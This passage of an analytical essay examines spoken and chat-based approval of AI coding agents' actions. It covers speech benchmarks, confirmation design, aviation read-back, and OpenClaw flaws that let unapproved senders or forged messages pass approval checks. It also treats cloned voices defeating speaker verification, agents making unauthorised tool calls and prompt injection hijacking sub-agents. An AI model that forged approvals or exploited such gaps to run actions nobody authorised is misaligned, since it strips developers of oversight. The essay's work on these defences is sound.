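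The software also has to decide when the person has finished speaking. Ivry and colleagues give the example of a customer who says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" for a house number. An agent that takes the short pause after "fifty" as the end of the sentence sends the parcel to the wrong address. In the same way, an agent could take "yes... sorry, no" as approval if it stops listening after "yes".

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, tested six voice systems on recordings of real people hesitating and correcting themselves. According to Ivry and colleagues, the benchmark shows that an early tool call can keep an outdated destination even when the speaker then corrects it.

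*Voice Agents* separates the moment when speech seems to have stopped from the moment when the system commits to an interpretation. A system can start preparing a reply when speech seems to have stopped, but delay the permission call until the speaker has had time to make a correction.

The voice assistant can misinterpret even a perfect transcript. People say "yeah" and "mm-hmm" while someone else is talking to show that they are listening, which linguists call backchannelling. If the assistant is halfway through explaining that a branch contains a colleague's work, "yeah" probably means "go on", but in text it looks the same as an approval. Models that receive the sound itself have more information, but *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they follow the words and neglect how the person spoke them.

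HAPI's assistant also has to choose between the tool that answers the request and the one that forwards a message to the coding agent. The developer's wording doesn't always make clear which one they want. "Cancel" is on HAPI's list of denials, but a developer who says "cancel the job" may be giving the agent a new task. "Go ahead" may be a reply to the assistant's offer to read out the test results rather than to the request.

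The developer gets little chance to catch any of these errors. In HAPI's examples, the assistant never repeats the action before approving it, and says "Permission approved" only afterwards. The errors may also be difficult to investigate later. HAPI logs transcripts unless the user turns this off, but it doesn't store the audio. If the transcript is missing the word "don't", the log will show that the developer said "allow it". A recording might show what the developer actually said, but whether one exists depends on ElevenLabs' retention policy.

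### How well voice agents complete tasks

Most recent tests measure whether a voice agent can complete a task, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran 278 such tasks with simulated callers. They scored agents only on whether the company's database ended in the correct state. The three systems they tested, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, processed audio directly instead of working from a separate transcript.

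With clear American voices and no background noise, the voice systems completed 31% to 51% of the tasks. With varied accents, street noise, dropped audio, coughs and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. GPT-5, a text model, completed 85%. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed 54%, so some of that gap reflects reasoning ability rather than hearing.

Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time in the 114 retail tasks. "Turn-taking" in the table covers interruptions, listening noises such as "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to other people.

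| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 percentage points and Google's by only one. A company that tests a voice tool only on its own staff could therefore miss a serious problem for other users. The exact figures call for some caution because the voices were synthetic and, as Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*, each accent in τ-Voice came with a different caller personality, which could also affect the result. The apparent improvement in xAI's system when turn-taking was added is probably due to chance.

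In their own benchmark, Bogavelli and colleagues varied accent and noise separately from the caller's behaviour. They tested 12 systems on 213 scenarios and found average drops in score of up to 0.314 on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the drop varied by system and metric.

A failed call in τ-Voice is one where the agent did not complete the task, which can happen even when it hears the words correctly. Two raters examined 91 failed calls on tasks that text models could do. The first critical error was the agent's mishearing in 26 calls and its faulty logic in 29. Better hearing alone would not have fixed most of the 91 calls.

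The usual measure of speech recognition is word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. It weights every word equally. If a developer speaks 200 words in a session and the software loses only the "don't" in "don't allow it", the word error rate is an excellent 0.5%, even though a refusal became an approval. Bogavelli and colleagues make the same point about a confirmation code, where one wrong character barely affects the score but makes the code useless to the caller.

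The τ-Voice scores also date from early 2026, and voice agents have improved a great deal since. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses a newer version of the test, the best system completed 82.8% of tasks in early December 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Live completed 75.0%. An easier test probably doesn't explain the rise, since GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model that Ray and colleagues tested, scored only 38.8% on the new version.

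### What changes when text becomes speech

Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, isolated the effect of speech more directly. They had synthetic voices read existing written tests of tool use aloud, so each spoken request had a written version with the same correct answer. On 313 requests that required a tool, the seven models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower when the request was spoken. Ivry and colleagues note that added noise changed the scores only modestly.

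This loss is much smaller than the gap in τ-Voice, partly because a τ-Voice task takes many turns and one mistake can ruin it. An agent that handled each turn correctly 97% of the time would get through 20 turns without a mistake only 54% of the time. A spoken approval is a single short turn, so Laskar and colleagues' result is probably the better guide. It may still be optimistic, because the test used synthetic speech read from finished sentences, while people hesitate and change their minds as they speak.

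Laskar and colleagues then sorted the cases in which a model succeeded with the text but failed with the speech. Most often, the model made broadly the right call but misunderstood a value in it, such as a name or number. Unlike a plain "yes", the reply "yes, but only test-login" contains such a value, so the agent could approve the right kind of action with the wrong branch.

### Which tests measure approval

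None of these tests measures how often a spoken "no" becomes an approval. Some τ-Voice calls involve confirming a change, as in Sierra's cancellation example, but the score covers the whole task. Bogavelli and colleagues come a little closer, because they include proceeding without a required confirmation among the failures that a correct final result can hide.

τ-Voice also measured whether systems ignored sounds that needed no response. OpenAI's system ignored only 6% of them, averaged across listening noises, coughs and remarks to other people, while the other two ignored 54% and 57%. In one call, the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else and the agent replied, "Sure, take your time." But replying to a stray remark is a smaller mistake than treating it as permission, and the 6% doesn't show how often a system would do that.

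The same OpenAI model scored 95.7% on a different test of conversation. Artificial Analysis describes that score as a weighted average of how a system handles pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels. This average can be high even if the system is weak in one of the four, so a buyer who wants to know how it handles backchannels such as "mm-hmm" would need the separate backchannel score.

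One study did measure permission decisions, though it tested people rather than machines. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with 343 and 594 participants, in which voice apps asked to use personal data. People accepted spoken requests less often than written ones, which the researchers took as a sign that spoken requests are harder to process. Changing the speed at which the voice said "Accept" and "Decline" made people more likely to accept. The way a voice assistant speaks a request could therefore influence a developer's approval before the developer answers.

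In their survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) found that only 13 of 91 evaluations checked executed actions or the state of an outside system. Only five of the 21 benchmarks on tool use and task outcomes used real human speech.

The missing test would not be hard to build. Ivry and colleagues propose giving an agent the same recording twice, once intact and once with a chosen word replaced by silence. For approvals, the recording could be "don't allow it", with "don't" silenced. An agent would pass if it detected the gap and asked what the developer said.

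Their scoring rules also suit approvals. In their parcel example, an agent fails if it guesses a missing house number, even correctly, or if it places a wrong order, even if it cancels the order later. By the same standard, an agent that invents a "yes" fails even if the developer would have agreed.

### How often a heard "yes" is wrong

The reliability of a heard "yes" depends on how often people refuse, as well as on the recogniser. Let *r* be the share of requests that the developer refuses and *e* the chance that the software hears "no" as "yes". If the software hears every real "yes" correctly, then:

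share of heard "yes" answers that are wrong = *re* / (*re* + 1 − *r*)

Suppose *e* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration. For 10,000 requests, the results would be:

| Requests refused | Refusals | Refusals heard as "yes" | Heard "yes" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

The 3% row matches the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code. Its 0.03% figure is low mainly because people rarely refuse. When someone has a reason to stop an action and refuses it, there is still a 1% chance that it will run.

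A permission classifier could move a system towards the 50% row. If the classifier lets routine actions through, the requests that still reach a person are more doubtful, and the person will probably refuse more of them. A "yes" heard through the same microphone and recogniser would then be less reliable. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so spoken approval of plans would fall between the two rows, with about 0.6% of heard approvals being wrong.

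Mistaking "yes" for "no" is more common but less harmful, because the developer has to repeat the answer but doesn't lose a branch. If the software transcribes 1% of "yes" answers as "no" and people refuse 3% of requests, about a quarter of the refusals it records are mistakes.

The formula leaves out approvals recorded when the developer hasn't answered. Suppose echo or a stray "yeah" triggers an approval on 0.5% of prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, 50 actions would run without human oversight. The harm might be small, because at the 3% refusal rate the developer would have refused only one or two of them, but nobody would have decided to allow the rest.

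### When to ask again

The rule for an ambiguous "the first one" also applies when speech recognition reports a "yes". The system should ask the user to confirm the answer when the probability of an error, multiplied by the harm it would cause, outweighs the inconvenience of asking.

Suppose a confirmation takes five seconds and catches every error. If 0.03% of heard approvals are wrong, confirming is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about four and a half hours of work. If 1% are wrong, the threshold falls to about eight minutes.

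Latif and colleagues derive a slightly fuller version. Let *p* be the chance that the action is what an entitled person wanted, *G* the benefit of a correct action, *C* the cost of a wrong one and *κ* the effort of answering a question. Acting at once is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and asking first is worth *G* − *κ*. The agent should therefore act without asking only if:

*p* ≥ 1 − *κ* / (*G* + *C*)

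The required confidence depends on the benefit *G* as well as the harm *C*, because a wrong action also fails to deliver what the person wanted. With *G* = 1 and *κ* = 0.3, an action with *C* = 1 needs 85% confidence, and one with *C* = 10 needs 97%.

*p* depends on more than the recogniser's confidence in its transcript. The speaker must also have been addressing the agent and been entitled to give the instruction, which may not be true if the voice is another person's or a clone. If each of these three conditions is 95% likely and they are independent, *p* is only about 86%, just above the threshold for the lower-stakes action and well below the threshold for the higher-stakes one. A system that approves whenever the transcript looks 95% certain therefore overestimates *p*.

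Questions can fail too, because the caller may mishear or hang up. If a question settles the matter only 80% of the time, and leaving the request undone loses only its benefit, the confidence needed to take the high-stakes action without asking falls from 97% to about 95%. Unreliable questions justify asking slightly less often, but they make little difference when a mistake would be serious.

Latif and colleagues built a separate decision step that chooses whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. On recorded audio, it cut the share of overheard side conversations that the agent acted on from 41% to 7–10%. It still served 83–85% of valid requests, provided that clarification worked. That would be a reasonable trade for an approval channel, since a missed approval usually just leaves the action waiting.

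The result for self-corrections is less certain because it came from a simulation based on the researchers' own assumptions, and real speakers may correct themselves later or less clearly. In the simulation, waiting before risky actions added a delay of 0.44 seconds and reduced how often the agent acted on words the speaker had corrected, from 38.6% of cases to 2.4%. Even so, half a second is a short wait before deleting something.

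### Three ways to confirm

Designers of spoken systems have several ways to confirm an answer:

| Method | What the developer might hear | What lets the action run |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "Delete test-login from the server? Say 'delete' or 'stop'." | Another answer |
| Implicit confirmation | "Deleting test-login in five seconds." | Silence |
| Read-back | "I heard: delete test-login but keep test-payments. Is that right?" | Agreement with the repeated details |

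Explicit confirmation is safer in a noisy place because the action doesn't run if noise covers the developer's answer. With implicit confirmation, noise can cover the developer's objection, and the action runs anyway. Implicit confirmation suits actions that the developer can easily undo. HAPI's "Permission approved" doesn't qualify even as implicit confirmation, because it gives the developer no time to object.

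Asking for a second "yes" adds less protection than it seems to, because the noise that spoiled the first answer is often still there for the second. If the software misheard 1% of refusals as approvals in each round, and the errors were independent, only 1 refusal in 10,000 would get through both rounds. If it misheard 30% of those refusals again in the second round, about 30 in 10,000 would get through. Asking for a different word, such as "delete", helps because neither a stray "yeah" nor a clipped "don't allow it" contains that word.

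Asking a narrow question also works better than asking the person to start again. In Latif and colleagues' version of the parcel example, the agent asks, "fifteen or fifty?" The customer then repeats only the number, and the agent has just two sounds to tell apart.

Read-back lets the developer check details, so it adds little when the reply is a bare "yes", which has no details to check. An assistant that says "I heard yes" hasn't told the developer what action the "yes" will approve. The assistant has to repeat the action, in words taken from the actual command rather than from the agent's description.

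### Hospitals and air traffic control

Hospitals use read-back when a laboratory phones through an urgent test result. For *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004), Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues had laboratory staff ask the people they called to repeat the message. This revealed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%), even though the listeners were trained staff with a strong reason to pay attention. The figure includes only errors that someone noticed, so it leaves out any that the read-back missed.

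In the hospital procedure, the nurse repeats the result and the laboratory staff, who know the correct one, can check it. In a spoken approval, the software has the command and the developer knows whether they want it. If the assistant repeats the action, the developer can catch the software's mishearing. If the developer says the action, such as "delete test-login", the software can also detect when they have the wrong branch in mind.

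Pilots and air traffic controllers use a similar check. A controller gives a clearance, which is permission to do something such as descend or take off. The pilot repeats the important parts, and the controller listens for mistakes. Kim Cardosi's 1993 analysis of recordings from US control centres found communication errors in fewer than 1% of messages. Controllers speak to pilots all day, so even this low rate produces some errors, and a controller who expects to hear the right altitude may not notice a wrong one.

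A correct read-back can also come from the wrong aircraft. Suppose a controller clears flight 415 to descend, and the pilot of flight 451 thinks the message is for them. That pilot may repeat the altitude correctly, so that only the flight number reveals the mistake. If both pilots answer at once, they can block each other's transmissions, and the controller may hear only part of either reply. Pilots therefore include their call sign in the read-back. For the same reason, an agent's confirmation should name the session and the target as well as the action, since "deletion approved" could refer to either of two projects.

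The 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, shows the danger of hearing only part of a reply. A KLM crew read back their route clearance and added that they were "now at take-off". The controller replied "OK" and then told them to stand by, but interference from another aircraft's transmission covered everything after "OK". The crew were already starting to take off without clearance. Hearing the full reply might have stopped them, though other factors, including fog and the crew's hurry to leave, also contributed to the accident.

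A developer who says "OK, but don't run it yet" takes the same risk, because a bad connection could cut off everything after "OK". Beginning with "stop" or "no" is safer. The assistant could also refuse to treat any answer as approval if the audio breaks up immediately after it.

### Spoken codes

Users could identify the action by saying its request ID instead of only "yes", but letters are hard to tell apart by ear. In American English, B, C, D, E, G, P, T, V and Z all end in the same vowel, so only a brief consonant separates most of them. M and N are also easy to confuse. So are F and S, particularly on an ordinary phone line, which removes the high frequencies that help to distinguish them.

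If the letters in Claude Code's request IDs are random, about 89% of the IDs contain at least one of the nine letters that rhyme. Spelling an ID slowly may not be enough. Ray and colleagues told their agents to ask callers to spell names and email addresses letter by letter, and the agents still got some wrong. A misheard ID would usually just fail, as a mistyped one would.

Pilots say "bravo" and "delta" because "B" and "D" sound alike. Few developers would want to spell out a request code that way in public, as in "yes, kilo foxtrot mike romeo alfa". A voice tool could instead give each request an ordinary word, such as "maple" or "river", and avoid reusing a word while an old answer might still arrive. "Yes, maple" takes about a second to say and is hard to mistake for "yes, river" or for a "yeah" that only meant the developer was listening.

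## Who gave the approval

A stranger who overhears the request can say "yes, maple" as clearly as the developer can. The word ties the answer to an action, but it doesn't show who spoke. A typed "yes kfmra" has the same weakness in a group chat, where everyone can read and copy the code.

Before acting on a "yes", the software needs to check whether a person sent it, who that person is, and whether they are allowed to approve the action. Passing one of these checks doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, the software might correctly identify a colleague who has no authority over the server, or treat a message from another AI agent as if the developer had typed it.

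### Who sent the answer

A chat message shows both the account that sent it and the room where it was posted. Anthropic tells developers who connect Claude Code to a chat app to check the account. If the software connecting them checked only the room, anyone in an approved group could give the agent instructions and answer its approval requests. A team might add a contractor to its project chat to follow the test results, without meaning to let the contractor delete branches.

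The Telegram and Discord bridges build their list of permitted accounts by pairing. The developer sends the bot a private message, the bot replies with a code, and the developer approves the code in the Claude Code session. The bridge then saves the account's platform ID and drops messages from accounts not on the list. A stranger who finds the bot might get a code too, but they would need access to the session to approve it.

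Which identifier goes on the list also matters. A Telegram account's number never changes, but its owner can change the username, and someone else may then take the old one. Versions of OpenClaw before 2026.2.14 accepted usernames. According to *CVE-2026-28480* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker who obtained a recycled username could pass as a permitted sender.

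OpenClaw now accepts only the numbers. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) also describes a repair tool that tries to find the number for each username on an old list. Operators should probably check its results, because if a username now belongs to someone else, the lookup would return the new owner's number.

A fixed number helps only if the message really came from Telegram. OpenClaw has an optional mode in which Telegram delivers messages to a web address. GitLab's security advisories list a flaw in that mode. If the operator hadn't set a secret for Telegram to include with each message, an attacker who could reach the address could send a forged message containing the developer's number.

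Even a genuine message identifies only an account, not the person holding the phone.

### Whether the sender may decide

People can be allowed to talk to an agent without being allowed to approve its actions. OpenClaw lets operators name the approvers separately, but in 2026 its developers had to fix several flaws that let people who weren't approvers answer approval requests.

OpenClaw users on QQ, a Chinese messaging app, could answer an approval request by typing a command or tapping a button. GitLab's *GHSA-mgq6-vr84-7m2j* (2026) explains that the typed command checked whether the sender was an approver, but the button did not. On Discord, the typed command did not check the approver list, so anyone who could send the bot commands could also approve a blocked action, according to OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026). OpenClaw added the missing check for Discord in version 2026.3.28. It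 added the check for QQ in version 2026.5.18, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-35630* (2026).

A third flaw affected programs that connect to OpenClaw, such as a web chat window. Each program needs one permission to send messages and another to answer approval requests. OpenClaw checked for the approval permission when a program answered a request directly. But a program that could only send messages could avoid this check by sending the chat command `/approve`, because OpenClaw's command handler then submitted the answer using its own high privileges. GCVE's *GHSA-MQPW-46FH-299H* (2026) describes the fix in version 2026.2.2, which requires the program that sends the command to have the approval permission itself. Miggo's *GHSA-hw9r-h9mr-4jff* describes a similar flaw in sessions linked to an outside chat app, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.18.

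Every route that can turn a blocked action into an allowed one needs the same check. Putting a single check at the point where the software accepts an answer would ensure this, because nobody could forget it when adding a new button. That would probably have prevented the QQ and Discord flaws. It wouldn't have been enough to prevent the third flaw, because OpenClaw already checked direct answers, and the command handler passed that check under its own identity. Each route also has to pass along who originally sent the answer.

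The check should also cover the kind of action. On Slack, someone the operator had authorised to approve only shell commands could also approve actions by plugins (add-on programs), according to GitLab's *GHSA-wv26-j37q-2g7p* (2026).

Corgea describes a flaw in which OpenClaw could treat an empty approver list as permission for anyone to approve. An outsider then needed only the request ID, which is easy to get if the software posts it in a chat. An empty list should mean that nobody on that channel can approve. An operator who forgot to fill it in would then notice the first time they tried to approve something, whereas a list that lets everyone approve can go unnoticed until a stranger uses it.

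These advisories describe what someone could have done, which isn't evidence that anyone did it. The risk was smaller for a developer working alone. GCVE's advisory says the `/approve` flaw mainly matters where several programs with different permissions share one installation. OpenClaw's code is public, so its flaws are easier to find and report than those of a closed product, and the number of advisories doesn't show that its approval checks are worse than anyone else's.

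### Several people and one microphone

In a chat, the platform attaches an account to every message, but a microphone in a car or meeting room picks up everyone, so the agent has to work out who is speaking. Background speech and commands hidden in other audio make this harder. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* that hearing a command doesn't establish its source, whom it was meant for or whether it carries authority.

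*μ-Bench* (Qihao Lin, Guanxu Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well voice agents serve several people at once. It used 100 scenarios, such as splitting a restaurant bill or authorising the restart of a computer service. Each scenario had eight versions, for 800 cases in total, which varied the number of people, how fluently they spoke and how much follow-up they needed. Simulated participants with their own goals and permissions reacted to what the agent said and did.

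Of the 13 systems in the study, four also ran the 408 cases that required tools. All four made tool calls that conflicted with what the speaker wanted or was entitled to. These unauthorised calls occurred in 21.81% to 71.81% of the sessions with tools, depending on the system. Many of those sessions still ended with the right result:

| System | Completed the task | Completed it with no unauthorised call |
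|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 57.6% | 46.6% |
| Seeduplex 3.0 | 50.0% | 26.0% |

About a fifth of the successful sessions with GPT-Realtime-2 and Grok Voice 3.0 included an unauthorised call, as did almost half of those with Seeduplex 3.0. A company that checked only whether the final records were correct would miss all of these calls.

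This happens partly because of how the tools identify the requester. Each tool call includes the ID of the person whose request it carries out, and the agent fills in that ID itself. The software checks whether that person has permission but cannot check whether that person was the one who spoke.

In one restaurant session, a server called Cameron, who had no permission to use the tools, asked for the party size. Gemini 3.8 Live mistook Cameron for Avery, a diner who could read the reservation, and read it twice under Avery's ID. It also refused to record that another diner, Blake, was paying only for their own food, although Blake had permission for that. The permission list was correct, but the agent supplied the wrong name, much as OpenClaw's command handler submitted answers under the wrong identity.

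The range of 21.81% to 71.81% includes calls that the software rejected and fairly harmless ones, such as looking up the party size, so it isn't the rate at which agents would accept an approval from the wrong person. The participants had synthetic voices, and a language model judged which calls were unauthorised. But the participants began by announcing their names, roles and permissions, which is more help than an agent would usually get.

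The four systems completed 20% to 29% fewer tasks with four to seven people than with two or three, across cases with and without tools. Better speaker recognition might help less than expected. In a test without tools, the researchers told a weaker model who was speaking, to whom, and whose request it was. This raised its success rate by only 2.8 percentage points, presumably because it still had to keep track of what each person wanted. That test didn't count unauthorised calls, though, and identifying the speaker correctly would probably matter more for those.

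### Whether people can recognise a cloned voice

Even an agent that always recognised the developer's voice could accept a fake, because current software can clone a voice from a short recording. People face the same problem, for example when a developer who is away rings a colleague and asks them to press "approve".

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, in which people judged a voice clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that these are different tasks. The colleague who answers the phone will probably wonder whether the caller sounds like the developer, and may never ask whether the voice is artificial.

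In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Each listener heard a real recording followed by a second one, then said whether both came from the same person.

| Second recording | Judged the same person |
|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the speaker | 59% |
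| A real recording of someone of the same gender and a similar age and accent | 26% |

The 59% is lower than Barrington and colleagues' 80%, perhaps because the recordings, cloning software and listeners differed. The 69% is a more useful comparison. Listeners rejected genuine recordings of the same speaker almost a third of the time, so a colleague who turned away every caller who sounded slightly wrong would often turn away the real developer.

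A colleague would know the developer's voice, whereas Tang and Groh's listeners failed to identify the speaker in 78% of their judgments. Earlier research they cite found that people are less likely to mistake one speaker for two when they know the speaker. That should make a colleague more likely to accept the real developer, but it doesn't show that people who know a voice are better at rejecting a clone of it.

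People did even worse with simulated scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts and told AI voices from human ones less accurately than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and expressiveness, which speech software increasingly imitates, and they often mistook real people for AI.

### Whether software can recognise a cloned voice

A speaker-verification system converts a recording into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored list for the user. If the two are similar enough, the system accepts the speaker. This works well against impostors using their own voices, but a cloned voice resembles the user's in the features the system measures.

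*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading system that has a false acceptance rate of only 0.01% on genuine speech. Voice clones from three cloning systems all got past it at high rates. The clones' average similarity scores were above 0.55, while two genuine recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. A buyer can't tell from the 0.01% figure how the system handles clones.

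Tang and Groh suggest training such systems on listeners' judgments to flag clones that people would hear as a different person. But a majority of listeners answered "different" for only 26% of the clone pairs, so a system that matched the majority perfectly would flag only about a quarter of them.

Another approach is to look for traces of artificial speech. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) combined such a detector with speaker verification. It measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. The default version's rate was between 1.0% and 3.5% for seven of ten attacks, and 9.1%, 11.1% and 24.2% for the other three.

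The average over those ten attacks is about 6%, but an attacker can choose the cloning method that works best. At 24.2%, the system would accept about one clone in four and, at the same setting, reject about one genuine answer in four. An attacker who could try repeatedly would probably succeed more often.

A voice tool can identify the developer by their account, as a chat tool can, if they speak through an app where they have already logged in. The tool then needs the voice only for the answer. Someone else could still pick up the developer's phone and answer, but cloning the developer's voice from a distance would no longer be enough to fake an approval.

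An ordinary phone line has no such login. The agent can check the caller's number, but only if the software applies the check. GitLab's list includes a flaw in OpenClaw's optional phone add-on that let unapproved and anonymous callers reach the agent, even though the operator had restricted who could call.

### When no person answered

Software can also record an approval that nobody gave, most directly when a program sends the answer itself. Anthropic's sample chat bridge for local testing accepts any message labelled as coming from "dev", and the sender writes that label. The bridge also broadcasts each request, with its ID, to any program on the same computer that connects to it. A background program that the agent started earlier could therefore read the ID and send back a "yes".

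This follows from the sample code, and Anthropic doesn't report that it has happened. Anthropic says a real bridge should check the chat platform's user ID. But anyone who adapts the sample also needs to keep the agent from getting whatever proves the approver's identity.

An agent might claim that the user approved an action, so Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and its descriptions of its commands from Claude Code's classifier.

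Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that also received the agent's messages and the tools' output. It performed worse on real cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The test added both kinds of text at once, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's messages.

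Anthropic presents a false claim of approval as a risk, not as something an agent had done. The documented failures are less blatant. When the classifier misread consent, and when Michael and Roesner's chatbot drafted an email unasked, each was responding to something the user had said, so neither mistook its own words for the user's. These failures may be harder to detect than an invented approval, because anyone who searches the conversation will find a real remark that looks like consent.

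Confusion about who wrote a message is more likely when one agent gives work to another. A language model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled with a role such as "user" or "assistant". When Claude Code's main agent hands a task to a second agent, that agent receives the instruction as a user message.

Suppose the developer asks the main agent to tidy up the project, and the main agent tells the second agent to "delete every branch on the server whose name starts with test". The developer never said this, but to a classifier that reviews only the second agent's conversation, it would look like a clear request from a person. The message also names the action and the target, as Anthropic's rule for approvals requires.

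Claude Code therefore runs the classifier before the handover, when the classifier can still see the developer's real messages and recognise that the instruction was the agent's own choice. The classifier can refuse the handover. It also reviews the second agent's actions as they come up, and checks the full history at the end in case text in a file or web page hijacked the agent partway through. If the final check finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a warning to the results instead of discarding them. The warning may help the main agent avoid relying on bad results, but it can't restore a branch that the second agent has already deleted.

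OpenClaw had a similar problem between sessions. CIRCL's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026) explains that versions before 2026.2.13 stored a message from one session to another as a user message, with no reliable sign of where it came from. OpenClaw now records the source and adds a short marker telling the model that the message came from another session. It kept the "user" role for compatibility with model providers.

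The stored record is more dependable than the marker because ordinary software can refuse any approval whose record names another session as the source. The marker works only if the model takes it into account and gives it the right weight. The advisory recommends that developers not use the role alone to decide who has authority.

That advice matters wherever a "yes" in the conversation can lift a block, as it can in Claude Code's auto mode. A message labelled "user" is evidence of consent only if the software reserves that label for what a person wrote. Claude Code's chat relay depends less on the label, because its verdicts bypass the conversation and nothing an agent writes there can substitute for a verdict.

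## When to ask a person and how much effort to demand

A developer may approve a dangerous command without reading it, even when software has confirmed that the developer sent the answer, matched the answer to the right request and displayed the real command. Anthropic now lets a classifier make most approval decisions. Other researchers think people would decide better if the system asked them different questions or asked at a better time. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often leave users to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that they can barely inspect or adjust.

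### The argument for letting a classifier decide

The case for replacing approvers has three premises:

1. People miss most dangerous requests.
2. A classifier misses fewer of them.
3. The decision should go to whoever misses fewer.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers supports the claim about people, although Yan's participants did much better in a different setting. The claim about the classifier rests partly on the same experiment, but Anthropic has published other evidence for it.

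A classifier could catch every dangerous action by blocking everything, so its false alarms matter too. In Anthropic's evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If such errors were independent, a session with 100 similar actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry, but the user isn't interrupted.

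Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a production database is one example. Auto mode did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested, too.

Two things could distort the comparison: users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's safety system may have flagged sessions unevenly across modes. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000, and the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would then be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though auto mode was no safer. This could happen if auto mode sessions ran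 longer and gave the safety system more to flag. Uneven flagging could also hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions each mode had or how many of them the system flagged.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore went beyond the attacks Apollo had shared.

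Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weak spots. Nobody tested human approvers on the same attacks, so the test doesn't show whether they would have done better.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop, and the test provides good evidence about the models but very little about the classifier. Against OpenAI's Codex, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these figures.

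In late October 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can still choose another mode. A shared code project can't turn on auto mode for them, because Claude Code ignores that instruction in a project's own settings, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The new default shows that Anthropic trusts its results, but it isn't further evidence for them. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests.

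### What a lower miss rate leaves open

A classifier that misses fewer dangerous actions than the average user is a good replacement for that user, but it may be a poor one for someone who reads every request. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve each action carefully, and still advises human review of high-stakes production changes.

The classifier's miss rate also depends on the task. It missed 17% of real oversteps in Anthropic's own evaluation, but it missed most of them when requests were deliberately vague. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that better models won't remove all such errors, because often only the user knows the missing information. For example, no model can tell from the command whether the developer promised a colleague to keep a branch until Friday.

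This is a good argument for asking people what they want, but a much weaker one for asking them to detect danger. People can answer "Does anyone still need test-payments?" using knowledge that the classifier lacks. To answer "Allow this command?", the developer has to notice a problem in a line of code, which Anthropic's testers mostly failed to do.

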